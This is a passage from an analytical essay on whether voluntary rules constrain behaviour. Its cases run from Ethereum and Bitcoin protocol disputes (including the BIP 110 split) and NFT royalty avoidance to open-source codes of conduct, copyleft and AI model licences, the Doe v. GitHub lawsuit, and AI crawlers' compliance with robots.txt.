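EIP-999, a proposal for a similar rescue, failed. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on. This froze about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked at Parity, proposed restoring the code in an upgrade. About 55 percent opposed it in a vote weighted by holdings, the upgrade teams never scheduled it, and the ether is still frozen.

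The two losses were worth similar sums in dollars, but The DAO involved about one ether in seven, spread over thousands of investors, and there was a deadline for stopping the thief. Parity's wallets held about half a percent of all ether, much of it belonging to a project that Parity's founders ran. By the time EIP-999 proposed restoring Parity's funds, the teams had also seen that a rescue could split the network. Both proposals were easy to write and technically feasible, but EIP-999 failed because too few people outside the affected group wanted it.

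### Why applications followed ERC-20

An ERC-20 token is a currency that a program on Ethereum issues and tracks. The ERC-20 proposal, which Fabian Vogelsteller and Vitalik Buterin published in November 2015, lists six functions that such a program should offer, including one to report a balance and one to transfer tokens. Ethereum doesn't check whether a program offers these functions, so a token without them still works.

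Token issuers followed ERC-20 even while it was formally a draft, because a wallet or exchange that could handle one ERC-20 token could handle all of them. A company launching a token in its own format would have had to ask each exchange to write special code. Hundreds of projects used the draft standard to raise money in 2017. ERC-20 is a coordination rule like those followed by the successful protocols Thaler and Aboba describe.

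Compliance was sloppy wherever mistakes had no consequences. Under ERC-20, a transfer should report whether it succeeded, but some large tokens, including the dollar-linked Tether, don't do this. Exchanges accepted Tether anyway, and programmers wrote adapters that handle both versions, so the issuers never had to fix their code.

### NFT royalties

A non-fungible token (NFT) is a unique token that usually stands for a picture or collectible. Artists liked NFTs partly because marketplaces paid them a share of each resale, often 5 to 10 percent. The marketplaces made these payments voluntarily, though many buyers and sellers believed that the blockchain guaranteed them.

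ERC-2981, from 2020, standardised how marketplaces request royalty information. A marketplace gives an NFT's program a sale price, and the program returns the royalty amount and the address to pay it to. The program cannot collect the money, because the function that moves an NFT from one owner to another has no record of the price or of whether there was a sale. People also move NFTs between their own wallets or give them away. The proposal acknowledges that payment must therefore be voluntary. So ERC-2981 combines a coordination rule (a common format for stating the royalty) with a restraint rule (paying it), much as robots.txt does.

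Suppose an NFT sells for $1,000 with a 5 percent royalty, on a marketplace that charges 2.5 percent. The seller keeps $925. On a rival marketplace that ignores the royalty and charges 0.5 percent, the seller keeps $995. Frequent traders will move to the rival, and the artist has no say. A marketplace that keeps paying royalties therefore loses customers to those that don't, even if its owners want artists to be paid.

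Sudoswap launched a new exchange in July 2022 that paid no royalties. X2Y2 began letting buyers choose whether to pay them in August, and LooksRare and Magic Eden made them optional in October. Blur, which was built for professional traders, opened that month with optional royalties.

OpenSea, then the largest marketplace, responded in November 2022 with a filter that creators could add to the code of new collections. It blocked transfers through a list of marketplaces that did not enforce royalties. OpenSea announced that it would collect royalties on new collections only if they used such a tool. Most older collections could not add the filter because their creators could not change the code after publishing it.

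Within months, Blur got around the filter by sending trades in filtered collections through Seaport, a program that OpenSea used for its own trades and had published for anyone to use. The filter could not block Blur's trades there without also blocking OpenSea's. By February 2023 Blur was handling more trade than OpenSea and was advising creators to block OpenSea if they wanted full royalties from Blur. OpenSea gave way the same week, temporarily dropping its own fee and letting traders on many collections pay as little as 0.5 percent in royalties. In August it announced that it would retire the filter at the end of the month and make royalties optional on the remaining collections after February 2024.

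Galaxy Digital, an investment firm, estimated that Ethereum collections had earned their creators more than $1.8 billion in royalties by October 2022. Nansen, an analytics firm, put monthly royalties at about $270 million in January 2022 and about $4 million in July 2023. Most of that fall came from the collapse of the NFT market, as trading dropped by roughly nine-tenths. Even in that smaller market, creators would have earned perhaps $27 million in July 2023 if royalty rates had not changed. By this rough estimate, royalty avoidance cost them around five-sixths of that amount.

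OpenSea looked like a weak gatekeeper. When Google began rejecting unauthenticated email, bulk senders had no other way to reach people with Gmail addresses, whereas an NFT trader could switch from OpenSea to Blur in a minute. OpenSea also competed with the companies it was trying to discipline, so it might lose any sale that the filter failed to stop.

Creators then began to control which marketplaces could trade their collections. ERC-721C, which the games company Limit Break introduced in 2023, lets a creator write a list of approved marketplaces into a collection's code, and transfers through any other marketplace fail. This is stricter than a blocklist, because a new marketplace has no access until the creator approves it. Magic Eden and Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape collection, opened an Ethereum marketplace in early 2024 that enforced royalties, and OpenSea added support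 for ERC-721C that April.

These contracts bind a marketplace that wants to sell the collection but would prefer not to pay. However, the restriction can also stop owners from using their NFTs in lending services or unusual wallets. Owners can sometimes get around the restriction by locking an NFT inside another program and selling the claim to it, and two people who trust each other can agree on a price in private. Creators accept these limits only if buyers want their collection badly enough to put up with them. An unknown artist who blocks the cheapest marketplaces may sell less.

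### Bitcoin's data limits

The most recent test of who controls a network's rules began with a default setting in Bitcoin Core. Bitcoin transactions can carry a small note in a field called OP_RETURN, and for years the software would not pass on a transaction whose note exceeded 83 bytes, roughly the length of a sentence. This relay rule did not affect which blocks were valid, so if a miner put a longer note into a block, every node accepted the block.

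In *Remove arbitrary limits on OP_Return (datacarrier) outputs*, petertodd (April 2025) proposed deleting the limit, arguing that it no longer did much. People could send large notes straight to a miner through services such as MARA Slipstream, use other node software that ignored the limit, or hide data in other parts of a transaction. The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* reports that developers agreed to a milder version. According to Bitcoin Core's release notes, version 30 raised the default to 100,000 bytes, which in practice removes the limit, but operators can set it back to 83.

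Opponents moved to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative that Dashjr maintains with stricter limits. In *policy* (January 2026), bensig asked Bitcoin Core to restore the old default and cited an estimate that about 20 percent of nodes were running Knots. Protos' *Bitcoin Core versus Knots disagreements go parabolic* quotes critics of such counts who put the true share as low as 2.6 percent.

The change in default had little effect on what people stored. *Recent OP_RETURN output statistics* (2026) examined the blocks from 22 September 2025 to 11 February 2026, a period that began shortly before version 30 came out. Of 24.4 million transactions with a note, 396 had one larger than 83 bytes. These larger notes made up 0.44 percent of all note data, and half of them were under 210 bytes. More than 96 percent of the 24.4 million transactions would also have met the 42-byte limit that Knots used to apply.

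By the earlier test, the 83-byte limit had not been binding many people. Most users did not want to exceed it, and those with more to store had other methods. The count covers only OP_RETURN, so it omits data put into Bitcoin in other ways, and operators who kept the old setting may have slowed the spread of large notes. Still, the count supports Todd's claim that the limit restrained little, and weakens the fear that lifting it would bring a flood of data.

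Opponents were more worried about those other methods, especially "inscriptions", which have embedded images and other files in Bitcoin transactions since 2022. Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, the text of BIP 110, makes the economic complaint that a person who stores an image pays one fee to one miner, while the operators of every node keep the image forever without receiving any of the fee. Asking miners to turn down these fees is a restraint rule. BIP 110 would have made that restraint compulsory for about a year by invalidating blocks that included OP_RETURN notes above 83 bytes or most other pieces of data above 256 bytes.

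Ohm conceded that no rule can stop people from splitting a file into small pieces and disguising it. The aim was to make storage more expensive and to signal that it was unwelcome. Ohm also acknowledged a small risk that some unusual transactions would freeze or lose funds. The proposal reduced this risk by exempting coins received before the rules took effect.

BIP 110's activation plan combined the two methods from 2017. Miners could adopt it early if 55 percent of blocks in a period signalled for it. Otherwise, from block 961,632, nodes running the software would reject blocks without the signal. This closely resembles BIP 148, and bips.dev's *Version bits with lock-in by height* describes a general version of the technique. Ohm justified the low threshold by saying that the problem was urgent and the rules were temporary. The design had no failure state, so the deadline would apply whether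 or not miners agreed.

| Proposal | Signals needed | If too few miners signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit under BIP 9 | 1,916 of 2,016 blocks (95%) | The proposal expires | Stalled until BIP 91 |
| BIP 148 | None | Its nodes reject other blocks from 1 August 2017 | Miners signalled first |
| BIP 91 | 269 of 336 blocks (80%) | The proposal expires | Reached threshold in July 2017 |
| BIP 110 | 1,109 of 2,016 blocks (55%) | Its nodes reject other blocks from block 961,632 | Split in August 2026 |

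Supporters were encouraged by the number of nodes. *BIP 110 update* (2026) announced at the end of March that more than 8 percent of publicly reachable nodes were running the software after two months. Miners barely responded. Di Salvo's *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow* reports that 51 of 2,016 blocks, or 2.53 percent, signalled support in the last full period before the deadline.

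The deadline arrived on Saturday 8 August 2026. The first block at the deadline height carried no signal of support for BIP 110, so nodes enforcing the proposal rejected it and split from the rest of the network. One group of miners produced two blocks on the new chain and then stopped. By Sunday afternoon the main chain was 111 blocks ahead. Ocean, a mining company whose team backed the proposal, told clients they might have been mining on the new chain when they thought they were mining ordinary bitcoin, and promised to reimburse them.

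Miners refused to join BIP 110 because every day spent mining on its split-off chain meant giving up a day's income. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks, and the new chain inherited the old difficulty. A miner with 1 percent of the network's original computing power could therefore expect about 1.44 blocks a day on either chain, worth 4.5 new coins before fees. Coins from the main chain had a ready market, but hardly anyone was likely to buy those from the split-off chain. Bitcoin's rules also prevent a miner from spending new coins until 100 more blocks have followed.

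Only a minority of nodes supported BIP 148 too, so the node count cannot explain why it ended differently from BIP 110. In 2017 companies and miners with most of the computing power had already accepted SegWit in principle, and most nodes already had the software to enforce it. Miners could comply by setting a marker. BIP 110 had no such coalition. Di Salvo names two prominent opponents: Michael Saylor, whose company holds more bitcoin than any other, and Adam Back, who heads the technology firm Blockstream. They objected more to an activation method that made a split likely than to limiting data. Miners had little reason to expect bitcoin buyers to follow the smaller chain.

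The day after the split, Atack (2026) proposed changing the status of *BIP 110* to Closed, a change any community member may make if nobody objects for four weeks. Greg Tonoski objected within the hour, claiming that BIP 110 had activated and that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. Anthony Towns replied that at less than one block every four weeks, the chain would need about 150 years to reach its next difficulty adjustment. Murch, a BIP editor, described the remaining chain as a separate currency.

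Its supporters drew the opposite conclusion. Dashjr, in *BLAKE2b Proof of Work (Consensus layer)*, argues that the blocks without signals were invalid, so the miners who built on them had attempted a hostile hard fork and their network had left Bitcoin. He estimated that his side kept about 0.15 percent of the earlier computing power and would have taken about 25 years to reach a difficulty adjustment. His group therefore carried out its own hard fork, starting from block 961,640, which replaced Bitcoin's mining puzzle with one that existing machines can't solve, so new miners could keep the chain going without the old ones.

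The dissenters now have a network with the data limits they wanted, much as Ethereum Classic's supporters kept their preferred rules. They have not changed what anyone may store on the Bitcoin network that nearly all miners still use. Each operator there can still change Bitcoin Core's 100,000-byte default.

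## Do codes of conduct and restrictive licences change what developers do?

Maintainers of an open-source project, unlike those of a cryptocurrency network, can enforce a rule by refusing contributions, because most users get the software from the original project rather than a separate copy. Codes of conduct rely on that power. Licences are backed by copyright law, so they can also apply to people who have no dealings with the maintainers.

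### The Contributor Covenant

The best-known code of conduct is the Contributor Covenant, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2014. It asks participants to respect other viewpoints and take criticism gracefully, and forbids insults, harassment and publishing people's private details. Maintainers may reject contributions or ban contributors who break it.

The Contributor Covenant spread quickly. More than 40,000 projects were using it in 2018, according to techpartner.news' *Linux developers adopt proper Code of Conduct*, and *Contributor Covenant* (2024), an oral history, mentions translations into more than 25 languages. Ehmke received years of abuse for promoting it, according to Ethical Source's *New chapter for Contributor Covenant*. The text is now in its third version, which Django (2026), a project that makes tools for building websites, adopted in April after updating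 its manual for handling complaints.

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adoption*, found 158,735 GitHub projects with a code of conduct. GitHub has offered a one-click template since 2016, so a project can adopt a code without deciding who will enforce it. More than three-quarters of the projects never changed the file, and 28 percent of the files contained no email address for complaints, though most of those linked to another page. The number of adopters is therefore weak evidence of how developers behave. AIGA Eye on Design's *Are Codes of Conduct Changing the Diversity Stats in Open Source* reports Ehmke's argument that a code with no enforcement plan is "worse than not having a code of conduct". One reason is that newcomers may rely on protection that doesn't exist.

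### How the Linux kernel handles a complaint

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. From 2015 its developers had a short "Code of Conflict", which advised people to "be excellent to each other" but did not describe any unacceptable behaviour. On 16 September 2018 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters it, replaced it with a version of the Contributor Covenant. Corbet (2018) reported in *Code, conflict, and conduct* that Torvalds announced the same day that he was taking a break to work on his own behaviour.

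The developers who signed the change wrote in the Linux kernel's *Contributor Covenant Code of Conduct* that the old text had failed to foster civility. Most kernel developers had no say in the decision. Corbet, a signatory, wrote in *The kernel's code of conduct, one week later* (2018) that many maintainers had never asked to police other people and did not know what the new text required of them. But the kernel's graphics developers had used a similar code of conduct since April 2017 without notable trouble.

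Under the Linux kernel project's current guide to its code of conduct, complaints go to a committee of volunteers and a professional mediator, which first tries to settle the matter with the people involved. If that fails, the committee asks for a public apology in the place where the offence happened. If the person refuses, the committee can recommend a ban of up to one development cycle (nine or ten weeks), which the project's Technical Advisory Board must approve by a two-thirds vote. According to the guide, a ban works only if maintainers and administrators cooperate by declining the person's changes, ignoring their messages or blocking their accounts.

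The Linux kernel's Code of Conduct Committee rarely restricts anyone. It received 46 complaints between September 2018 and March 2025, according to the reports collected in the kernel's *Code of Conduct*. Shuah (2025), in *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025*, counted three more over the next six months, and Shuah (2026) counted another three in the six months after that. Over the whole period the committee restricted two people, both in the year to March 2025. Many complaints were about conduct that the code allows. All ten received between October 2022 and September 2023 came from disputes over ordinary code review or a maintainer's refusal to accept a change.

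Fedora, a community that packages Linux for desktop computers and servers, publishes similar figures. It opened 106 reports from 2020 to 2025 and issued 23 warnings, four suspensions and two bans. Reports fell from 20 in 2020 to 14 in 2025. Fedora's committee sees this as a healthy sign, and it may be, but people might also have stopped reporting problems. Sanction counts are similarly hard to interpret without knowing how much misconduct occurred.

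### The bcachefs case

The best-documented sanction concerns Kent Overstreet, the lead developer of bcachefs, a system for storing files on disk. He regularly sent Torvalds pull requests, or requests to merge a batch of changes. In 2024, about a year after Torvalds accepted bcachefs into the kernel, Overstreet told a respected developer in a mailing list argument to have his head examined and, in cruder words, to leave.

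The committee asked Overstreet for a public apology. He refused, according to Leemhuis in *Linus Torvalds suspends Bcachefs developer for code-of-conduct violation*. The 2018 code already let maintainers ban people, but the project had never written rules for doing so because earlier offenders had usually apologised. The committee drafted the rules after the incident, and they entered the kernel's documentation hours before Overstreet made the dispute public. The board then approved one measure, under which Torvalds was to decline all of Overstreet's pull requests for Linux 6.13, the version then in development. Phoronix's *Linux CoC Announces Decision Following Recent Bcachefs Drama* reproduces the text of the measure.

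Torvalds enforced this by leaving the changes out. Overstreet could still publish his code for users to install, but for one development cycle he lost his usual route to ordinary Linux users. The committee could not have imposed this penalty without Torvalds. Leemhuis reports that many developers had feared Torvalds would do nothing, since he had overlooked several earlier breaches of the project's procedures. The rules may have constrained Torvalds as much as Overstreet, by making it harder for Torvalds to ignore the problem again.

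The sanction did not end the conflict. In August 2025, the developer Theodore Ts'o told Overstreet on the Linux kernel mailing list that many colleagues wanted bcachefs removed because of his behaviour, not his code. The final break came over procedure, after Overstreet submitted a new feature at a stage when the project accepts only fixes, as Linux Journal's *Bcachefs Ousted from Mainline Kernel* describes. Torvalds declared bcachefs "externally maintained" that month (Corbet 2025, *Bcachefs goes to "externally maintained"*), and then deleted it from Linux 6.18. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 6.18 to Ship Without Bcachefs* quotes his explanation that bcachefs now existed as a separate add-on and the copy in the kernel was out of date.

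The committee's ban lasted about ten weeks. Torvalds later removed bcachefs indefinitely, which required no conduct ruling. Both measures took effect because he controls the main copy of Linux. Maintainers who write rules on AI-generated contributions have the same power to refuse a pull request.

Most kernel developers have more to lose from a ban than Overstreet did. He had spent years building bcachefs largely on his own and raised donations for it directly from users, so he could continue developing it outside the kernel. A ten-week ban would be much more awkward for a developer whose employer pays for work on the main kernel.

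### What the studies measured

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on whether a written code changes decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics for people who work with computers. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer.

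The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then answered the same 11 questions about difficult situations, such as whether to take company code home to finish a job. Each question offered two actions and an "unsure" option.

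Neither students nor professionals who saw the code of conduct answered any question significantly differently from those who did not. For example, 27 of the 29 students who saw it chose to stay late at the office rather than take source code home, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. The researchers based their design on a 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect, although several other studies of business codes have found one.

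The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With around 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed any shift smaller than 25 or 30 percentage points on a given question. The largest gap among professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71 percent of those who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The experiment also measured whether reading a code changed what people said they would do, with nobody watching and nothing at stake, so it doesn't show whether a committee that can ban people changes their conduct.

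One side result suggests that making developers aware of real scandals might also influence them. One question was modelled on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and 19 students mentioned that scandal afterwards. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

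Sun and colleagues studied real projects on a much larger scale, matching 4,684 GitHub projects that adopted a code of conduct before 2020 with projects that did not. Each pair had the same main programming language, began within four weeks of each other, and had similar numbers of stars, contributors and code changes. They then compared how the two groups changed after the adoption date, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens afterwards is the effect of the code.

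| Period after adoption | New contributors | Existing contributors who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +2% | +2% |
| 3 months | +8% | +4% |
| 6 months | +9% | No significant change |
| 12 months | +11% | No significant change |

These percentages are approximate conversions of the study's logarithmic estimates. A project that would otherwise have gained 20 newcomers in six months would gain about 22. The 12-month figures are less reliable than the one-month figures because they are based on less than a third as many observations.

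The study measures who joined and left, but not how anyone behaved. The existing contributors who stopped may have been the people the rules were aimed at, people who objected to having rules, or people who would have left anyway. Maintainers may also adopt a code when they are about to recruit, and the recruiting would then account for some of the newcomers. The researchers allowed for other signs of openness, such as a contributing guide, but could not observe the maintainers' plans.

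Sun and colleagues cite two studies, one covering the 500 most popular GitHub projects and the other covering 149 communities, that found no significant effect of codes of conduct on diversity. They also cite a study of women's online discussions that suggests codes can help. Overall, there is fair evidence that a code of conduct attracts some newcomers, but very little on whether it reduces abuse.

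### Copyleft

Overstreet could continue with bcachefs outside the kernel because Linux's licence lets anyone copy, change and distribute the software. Copyright normally forbids copying without the owner's permission, which the licence grants. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the author's copyright notice. Under a copyleft licence such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, anyone who distributes the program or a modified version must also offer recipients the source code on the same terms.

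Copyleft is a restraint rule, because companies that improve a program would often prefer to keep the improvements secret. It has bound some of them. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular router from Linksys, which Cisco bought that year, ran on Linux, although Linksys had not released the code. Linksys published it under pressure, and volunteers used it to build OpenWrt, a replacement router operating system that is still in use. The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in 2008 over continuing breaches, and Cisco settled the next year by paying the foundation and appointing someone to oversee compliance.

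In 2008, a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model railway software, that a person who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright as well as breaking a contract. The ruling strengthened licensors' claims because courts can more easily order an infringer to stop, while a contract claim usually depends on proving a financial loss, which is difficult when the software was free.

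Some companies respond by avoiding copyleft software. The GPL requires sharing source code only when someone distributes a program, so a company that runs a modified version on its own servers doesn't have to share anything. The stricter Affero GPL closes this gap by extending the requirement to modified versions that people use over a network. Google forbids its employees to use software under the Affero GPL, so it complies without having to publish any code.

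### Licences that restrict what people do with AI models

The GPL lets people use a program for any purpose, but several newer licences for AI models forbid particular uses. The main family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under another a month later.

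Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to break the law, exploit children, harass people, spread falsehoods in order to harm others, or make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. It also forbids using the model to give medical advice or predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. The licence borrows this rule from copyleft, but it does not require anyone to publish source code.

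Meta's licence for its Llama models has similar prohibitions, including on military uses, weapons and unlicensed professional advice. It also protects Meta's business by requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which affects only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. The first versions also barred people from using Llama's output to improve rival language models. Meta dropped that ban in 2024, but told developers who train a model this way to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

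Both kinds of licence became common. Researchers involved in RAIL counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using its licences by the end of 2023, and Meta announced in March 2025 that Llama models had reached a billion downloads. Downstream compliance looks poor. An audit published in 2025 traced models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5 percent of cases where an application incorporated a model, its developers had dropped restrictive terms by publishing under a permissive licence. Many may not have read the terms.

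There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit over the use restrictions in either licence. In one widely reported case, a likely breach, Chinese researchers with links to the military published a paper in 2024 on ChatBIT, an intelligence tool built on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw files that people had already downloaded. Within days of the news, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

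The compliance condition may explain why use restrictions are harder to enforce than copyleft. A programmer can buy a router that contains Linux and take it apart, so a violation is fairly likely to be caught. A model that screens asylum seekers may run inside a government office that outsiders never see. Many people also have a reason to complain about copyleft violations, because they want the source code. The person harmed by a misused model is usually not a party to the licence and may not know which model was involved.

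Courts have not settled whether anyone owns copyright in a trained model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. If nobody does, a RAIL or Llama licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the files from a third party may never have agreed to it.

### The argument over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. The definition bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of activity. The RAIL and Llama licences do not meet this definition. The OSI has repeatedly criticised Meta for calling Llama open source.

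The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, applies the same idea to models. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. Developers must also provide the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Some long-standing open-source advocates thought the definition was too weak because it does not always require developers to release the training data itself.

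Supporters of the OSI's position argue that a use restriction makes every user guess whether their purpose is allowed. A hospital might avoid a model that could safely summarise patients' notes because its lawyers are unsure whether a summary counts as "medical results interpretation". If each developer adds a different list of forbidden uses, software that combines several models inherits all of them. Supporters also argue that legislatures should decide which uses are illegal, because a company that writes its own list can change it whenever its interests change, as Meta did over defence work.

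Supporters of RAIL reply that a general-purpose model differs from an ordinary program because the same files can serve thousands of harmful purposes, many of which the developers know about before any law covers them. They see a licence as a way to share a model widely without approving of everything people do with it. They also compare their restrictions to copyleft, which limits users' freedom to protect other people. A restriction might still stop a company with a cautious legal department, even if criminals ignore it.

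The last of these arguments is plausible, since Google's treatment of the Affero GPL suggests that large companies read licences. But it also means that the restrictions affect careful users most, and they are probably the least likely to cause harm. Nobody has measured how many harmful uses the restrictions prevented or how many useful ones they discouraged, so the disagreement rests mainly on guesses about both.

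Some developers have dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached a RAIL-style list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024, then released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence the following month. A developer who restricts use risks losing users to a rival who doesn't, much as OpenSea lost NFT traders to marketplaces that did not enforce royalties.

### Do licence terms reach training?

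Companies train coding models on huge amounts of open-source code. Most of that code's licences, including permissive ones, require anyone who copies it to keep the author's notice, but a model's output usually comes without one. In November 2022 anonymous developers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over this in *Doe v. GitHub*. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, they claimed that the companies had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and other laws by training the coding assistants Codex and Copilot on the developers' code.

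The developers' main claim was under Section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing information such as the author's name or the licence terms from a work. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. Damages under Section 1202 are at least $2,500 per violation, and plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss. In their complaint, the developers estimated 3.6 million violations, assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful suggestion and that each suggestion broke the law in three ways. At the minimum rate, the damages would come to $9 billion.

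In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with a contract. In 2024 he dismissed the main DMCA claims because he read the law as covering only identical copies of a work, and the developers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced any. Their breach-of-contract claims survived, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub, again* (2024) reports.

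In September 2024 the judge allowed the developers to appeal immediately on the question of identical copies (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard the case on 11 February 2026. The developers asked the judges to revive their claim that the companies had stripped copyright information from their code (Eslinger, 2026, *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI*). The court had published no opinion by late May 2026, according to the case page on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

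Publishers support the developers. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and others in arguing that the statute does not mention identical copies. If it did require them, a company could escape the law by changing a few words or renaming a few variables. But a broad reading could make people liable for writing something similar to an existing work without reproducing its notice, even though they removed nothing.

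A victory on appeal would not settle whether a licence can forbid training, because licence conditions matter only to someone who needs the licence's permission. Fair use is copying that the law allows without the owner's consent. If US courts treat training as fair use, a company can train on GPL code without accepting the GPL, though it might still be liable for output that reproduces the code. No US court has ruled that training on copyleft code obliges a company to release its model under the same licence.

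GitHub has changed Copilot somewhat. In 2022, before the lawsuit, it added an optional filter that checks suggestions of about 150 characters or more against public code on its site and blocks those that match. It later added a feature that shows users where matching code came from and under what licence. GitHub gave up little by making these changes, since by its own estimate only about 1 percent of suggestions contained a match that long.

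## Do AI companies obey robots.txt?

Unlike open-source code, most web pages carry no licence. Owners who state whether AI companies may collect their pages usually do so in a robots.txt file. Compliance with robots.txt is easier to measure than compliance with most voluntary rules, because the website's log records each request for a page.

### How the file works

A website owner puts the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, where any crawler can find it. A short one might read:

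```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each block begins with the name of a crawler. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, may fetch everything, while GPTBot, which collects pages that OpenAI may use for training, may fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own block, and those crawlers may fetch everything except the drafts folder. That exception doesn't apply to Googlebot, because a crawler with its own block follows only that block.

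The engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly behaved crawlers had become a nuisance to website owners. Crawler operators adopted it informally, and the IETF did not publish it as a standard, RFC 9309, until September 2022. Koster wrote the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), with three Google employees. It describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

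The standard contains several MUSTs for operators who choose to follow it. A crawler that downloads the file MUST follow the rules it can read. If a server error prevents the download, the crawler MUST assume that every page is off limits. Koster also warned that listing a private folder in the file reveals its location, so an owner who needs secrecy should use a password or something similar.

### Why search engines obeyed

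Search engines lost little by obeying robots.txt. Site owners mostly used the file to keep crawlers away from pages that no searcher would want, such as shopping baskets and endless calendars, and skipping those pages saved search engines time and bandwidth. Owners also wanted visitors from search results, so few of them banned a search engine completely. A search engine that ignored the file would have given owners a reason to block its addresses. In the compliance condition, F therefore usually exceeded G without any policing. This makes search engines' long record of obedience weak evidence that robots.txt can bind anyone.

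AI gives publishers less reason to let crawlers in and companies less reason to obey robots.txt. A company that trains a model on an article does not send the publisher any visitors in return. The pages that publishers now exclude are often their best ones, so the company gives up more by obeying.

Sites with the most valuable pages are the most likely to ban AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file banned at least one AI crawler in 2025, up from 23 percent in September 2023. By contrast, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) checked the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies in October 2026 and found that only 3.2 percent banned a training crawler. Those companies publish mostly marketing and documentation, which they want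 people to find.

Some people who object to AI crawlers cannot use robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) and found that 59 percent had never heard of the file. Of the eight website hosting services that artists used most, four gave them no way to change it, and only the paid version of Wix let them edit it freely. Squarespace offered a simple switch against AI crawlers, but only 17 percent of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on. The lack of a ban in a site's robots.txt is therefore poor evidence that the owner consents to AI crawling.

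### Three kinds of AI visitor

An AI company may visit a website for three purposes, and large companies now use a separately named bot for each. A training crawler collects pages in bulk to train models. A search crawler collects pages for an index, from which an AI search engine later picks pages to cite. A user-triggered fetcher loads a page to help an AI assistant answer a question a person has just asked.

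| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | – |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
| User's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |

Separate crawler names let a site owner accept one use and refuse another. According to OpenAI, a site can allow OAI-SearchBot, and so appear in ChatGPT's search answers, while refusing GPTBot. If a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it once for both purposes.

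Googlebot gathers pages for Google's search engine. A site owner who objects to AI training can add a robots.txt rule for "Google-Extended", a label that no crawler uses. Googlebot visits the page either way, so server logs can't show whether Google obeys the rule, and an outsider has almost no chance of catching a breach. An owner who distrusts the label can block Googlebot itself, but the site may then disappear from Google's search results.

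### The first tests

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt banned every crawler, and the other's banned each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being asked to. Seven obeyed: two from OpenAI and one each from Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read robots.txt but downloaded pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which the researchers could not explain.

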